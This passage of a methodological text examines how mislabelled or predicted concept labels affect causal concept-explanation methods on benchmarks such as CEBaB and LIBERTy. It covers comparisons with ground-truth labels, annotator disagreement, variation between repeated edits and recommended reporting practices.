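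Correcting regression coefficients can improve individual explanations computed from them. With mislabelled training data, the linear S-Learner estimated the effect of food as 0.384 instead of 0.300 for every new review, so correcting its coefficient fixes all these estimates. Even with corrected coefficients, a logistic S-Learner would return 0.61 instead of 0.55 for a review with a wrong service label. For Approx, one can correct the mean estimate over many reviews, but this leaves the individual estimates unchanged.

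Even for averages, predict-then-debias recovers only the estimate that the same explanation method would give with human labels. In the earlier example, confounding made CONEXP's estimate of the effect of service twice its true size, and debiasing would not correct that error.

For a single review, a practical alternative to correcting the bias is to show how much the answer depends on the uncertain label. In the earlier example, Approx estimates the effect of better food as 0.55 if the service was good and 0.35 if it was bad. If the service label is uncertain, a program can report both numbers or ask the user to read the review and choose the label.

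## Should methods be compared with ground-truth or predicted labels?

Researchers can use human labels on a benchmark such as CEBaB to measure how well a method estimates effects when its inputs are correct, and predicted labels to measure how well it would do so for a user with a new review.

### The case for predicted labels

Abraham and colleagues chose to predict the labels that the S-Learner needs because they "might not always be available" at test time. Few people who want an explanation of a new review have labels for it from five people, so a score obtained with human labels overstates how good an explanation they would get. Toker and colleagues also chose prediction in LIBERTy, although the true values are recorded, because they assume that an explanation method has no direct access to those values.

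In this argument, the concept classifier is part of the explanation method. If a method needs a component that sometimes fails, a realistic test has to include the failures.

Using human labels can also hide a difference between methods. In the earlier logistic example, the S-Learner and Approx both return the exact effect when every label is right, so comparing them with human labels shows no difference. When 10% of the service labels are wrong, the S-Learner's mean error is 0.007 and Approx's is 0.019. How much a wrong label increases a method's error depends on how the method uses the label, and a test without wrong labels can't measure this.

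### The case for ground-truth labels

A score computed with predicted labels depends on both the method and the concept classifier. A better classifier improves the score even though the method is the same, and it can change the ranking of methods.

Suppose one method has an error of 0.40 when all three control labels are right and 0.80 otherwise, while a second method uses no labels and always has an error of 0.53 (the figures are invented). If each label is right 87% of the time, independently, all three are right for 66% of reviews, and the first method's error is 0.54, higher than the second's. At 89%, all three are right for 70% of reviews, and the first method's error is 0.52, lower than the second's. These two accuracies correspond to the macro-F1 scores of CEBaB's BERT concept classifiers after training on the exclusive and inclusive sets. The choice of training set for the classifiers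 could therefore change which method ranks first, even though it has nothing to do with either method.

Some users can also afford human labels, which weakens the case for predicted ones. Abraham and colleagues paid crowdworkers $0.35 per batch of ten examples, so five people's judgements on one example cost about 18 cents. That is too much for a company that wants to explain millions of reviews, but not for an applicant's lawyer who wants to explain one rejection. Users like the lawyer can also read the text and correct the labels themselves, although a single reader is less reliable than a majority of five. For these users, the score with human labels is more relevant.

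### Measuring the gap

Researchers can answer both questions by running each method with ground-truth labels and again with predicted ones. The difference between the two errors is the error that prediction adds. If it is small, a better concept classifier would hardly help, and researchers should work on the estimator. If it is large, better labels are worth obtaining.

Both runs should use the same reviews, the same explained model and the same trained version of the explanation method, so that only the test-time labels differ. Approx may find a match with one set of labels and none with the other, so its two errors should cover only the reviews for which both runs found a match, with the number of failures reported separately.

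Reporting squared L2 errors also helps, because the squares of unrelated errors add up. In the earlier example, differences in wording alone gave a root-mean-square error of 0.20, and label mistakes raised it to 0.28. If the wording had contributed 0.50, the same mistakes would have raised the error only to 0.53, and the labels would seem to matter less. The mean squared error rises by 0.036 in both cases.

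Human labels have a built-in advantage on CEBaB because they determine which texts form an edit pair. The two texts must have the same majority label on every control concept. A method that uses these labels therefore matches the benchmark on which concepts stayed fixed, even where the annotators misread the review. So some of the gap between results with human and predicted labels comes from predictions that differ from the annotators' labels but aren't wrong.

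### Fairness between methods with different information

Abraham and colleagues describe CEBaB as a "level playing field" for methods with different assumptions, including different access to ground-truth concept labels. It is level in that all methods are evaluated on the same edit pairs and against the same reference effects. But Abraham and colleagues also attribute the lead of Approx and the S-Learner partly to the labels these two receive, which suggests that the ranking partly reflects differences in label access.

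One remedy is to rank methods only against others with the same access, but this leaves few comparisons among the seven methods on CEBaB. Sorting them by both label requirements and model access gives four groups, two of which contain only one method each (CONEXP and CausaLM).

Such groups also don't match the choice that users face. Someone who can only query the explained model, but has a labelled training collection, can choose among Approx, the S-Learner and CONEXP. Someone who also has the weights can use TCAV, ConceptSHAP and INLP as well. The useful ranking for each user covers every method whose requirements they can meet, so a method with modest requirements belongs in many rankings.

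A single ranking of all the methods a user can run seems fair when the labels are predicted. A concept classifier needs only the text of the new review and a labelled training collection, so anyone who can train the S-Learner can also produce predicted labels. These labels are available even for methods that don't currently use them, and Abraham and colleagues suggest extending INLP to use them along with the direction of the change. A single ranking seems unfair when the labels come from humans, because some methods then receive information from five readers that the others cannot use. Scores obtained with human labels are better for comparing methods that take the same labels, such as Approx and the S-Learner.

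This holds only if every component is trained on comparable data. A concept classifier trained on CEBaB's inclusive set has learned from human edits, which could also benefit the method that uses its predictions. Abraham and colleagues write that the methods they evaluated did not use the edited training texts, which suggests but does not confirm that their classifier was trained on the exclusive set.

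Telling a method the direction of the change can also give it a hidden advantage. In the benchmark, a direction such as "from negative to positive" comes from the human labels of an edit pair, so it gives the method the correct factual value. If a user supplies only the intervened value, a fair test of CONEXP or the S-Learner would use a predicted factual value as well.

### What the label is supposed to be true of

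A food label could record how good the food was, what the review expresses about it, or what most readers take the review to express. In one CEBaB edit, a crowdworker removed the opinion of the food and left "Every request was honored and very friendly staff." The diner's food had some quality, but the sentence expresses no view of it. Three annotators labelled the food unknown and two labelled it positive.

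CEBaB's labels describe the text of each original or edited review rather than the restaurant, since food is labeled "unknown" when the text doesn't reveal its quality. However, the edits start from an imagined change in the dining experience, because editors were asked to write the review that would have been written if part of that experience had been different.

The text is the better standard for the control concepts because the explained model receives only the review. Good service that the diner never mentioned cannot affect the model's output. If Approx matched a review that doesn't mention the service with one that praises it, its estimate would wrongly include the effect of that praise.

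Pryzant and colleagues similarly distinguish between the property a writer intends, the property a reader perceives and the label a classifier assigns. They prove that the effects of intention and perception are equal under several assumptions, including that the two always agree. They consider this reasonable for their Amazon reviews, where the writer also gives a star rating that makes the intended sentiment clear. In their setting, the reader who perceives the property also produces the outcome, as when an employee reads a complaint and decides how quickly to answer. In concept-based explanation, the explained model produces the outcome. Annotators can report how people read a text, but the model may respond to the same words differently.

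LIBERTy's labels are closest to what the text was intended to convey, because the procedure fixes each value before GPT-4o writes the text. Annotators could neither find nor infer 15% of the values in the job applications, so the recorded labels for those values contain information that the text apparently lacks. Toker and colleagues think the language model may have filtered out socially sensitive details. Giving an explanation method the recorded value may not help in these cases, since the explained model has no access to it.

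### Agreement and the no-majority rule

CEBaB's concept labels have five annotators and three possible values, so a label lacks a majority only when the annotators split two, two and one. This happened for 667 of 46,653 concept labels (1.4%), most often for ambiance (1.9%) and least often for noise (0.8%). Star ratings, which have five options, lacked a majority for 12% of the texts.

CEBaB keeps texts with split votes out of its test set. One split vote sends the original review and all its edits, 6.6 texts on average, to the training data, so the rule also excludes unambiguous texts. As a result, about 15% of the texts in the inclusive training set lack a majority star rating, while every test text has one. Ordinary reviews include ambiguous ones, so results on CEBaB's test set probably underestimate how much worse methods do with predicted labels than with ground-truth labels.

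Even the remaining labels are not equally reliable. Abraham and colleagues print a random sample of 16 texts from the development set, with all five votes on the edited concept. The annotators were unanimous on nine texts, but four had only three votes for the winning label. If 60% of all readers would choose that label, a new panel of five would give it a majority only 68% of the time. Sixteen texts are too few to estimate precisely how common such disagreement is, but they show that a concept classifier can be counted as wrong on a review about which people disagree.

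Filtering by agreement is still common. For example, *UrduMMLU* (2026), a collection of exam questions, excluded 1,611 of 16,070 otherwise usable questions because annotators disagreed on the answer. This makes sense for an exam, where disagreement often means that the question is faulty. But a restaurant review isn't faulty just because it is vague, and someone may well want to know why a classifier gave it two stars.

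A majority vote also discards information that can affect rankings. *STABLEVAL* (2026) examined judgements by 65 people on 960 answers from six AI systems, and annotators were unanimous on only 16.6% of them. When it left out some annotators, rankings based on majority votes were less stable than those from two other ways of combining the judgements. CEBaB's annotators agree far more often, so the problem should be smaller there. Researchers can check this by scoring unanimous and closely divided reviews separately, since CEBaB includes every vote.

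### Variation between repeated edits

The reference effects also vary, because editors differ. CEBaB's 176 pairs of repeated edits give some idea of how much. In 132 of these pairs, both edits have a majority star rating, and most of those ratings differ by at most one star. In the other 44, at least one edit has no majority. The differences are smaller for average ratings, partly because one changed vote can move the majority by a whole star. For example, votes of 5, 5, 5, 4 and 4 give a majority of five stars and an average of 4.6, while votes of 5, 5, 4, 4 and 4 give a majority of four stars and an average of 4.4.

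These figures describe human ratings, but the reference effects use the explained model's outputs. Running the explained model on both edits of each pair would show how much the reference effects vary. Suppose its outputs differ by a root-mean-square distance of 0.30. The individual effect is defined as an average over possible texts, so a single edit would typically lie 0.30/√2 = 0.21 from that average. Even a perfect explanation method would then have a root-mean-square error of 0.21, so methods should be compared by how far their errors exceed this minimum. Using the average of two edits as the reference would lower the minimum to 0.15. Toker and colleagues mention averaging over several counterfactuals as an alternative to switching off the randomness in the text generator.

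Some studies use no human edits. In *Walk the Talk?*, an auxiliary language model writes the changed questions, and a regression estimates the effects on the assumption that similar concepts have effects of similar size. If the same language model wrote the reference texts and predicted the concept labels, the same errors could affect both the texts and the labels, which would make predicted labels look better than they are.

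### What a study should report

Most of the uncertainty about the published comparisons comes from missing details that would take little space to report:

- The source of every concept value, for training and for test time: the user, human annotators, the data-generating procedure or a classifier. This includes the factual value of the changed concept and the labels of candidate matches. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, settle the matter for their training objective in one sentence, which specifies dataset labels instead of the predicted presence of a concept.
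- The concept classifier's training data and its accuracy for each concept, preferably with a confusion matrix. A single score for all four concepts could hide poor performance on the one that affects the explained model most. The share of reviews with every control label right is also useful, because it can't be calculated from the separate accuracies unless the errors are independent.
- ICaCE-Error with human labels and with predicted ones, on the same reviews. Reviews without a full set of human labels have to be left out of both runs, and the study should give their number.
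- The error on reviews where a prediction was wrong, again with both kinds of label. Suppose 34% of reviews have a wrong control label, and the mean error on these is 0.70 with predicted labels and 0.60 with human ones. The mistakes then add 0.10 on these reviews and 0.034 overall. Comparing the 0.70 with the error on correctly labelled reviews could exaggerate the damage, because reviews that are hard to label may also be hard to explain.
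- How far annotators agreed, and what happened to the texts on which they did not. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents deal with risk, lists 165 items with unanimous labels, 67 with a majority and 11 ties. It explains why eight others were dropped, and it records the final labels separately from the annotators' own.
- The variation between reference effects for the same change, where repeated edits exist.
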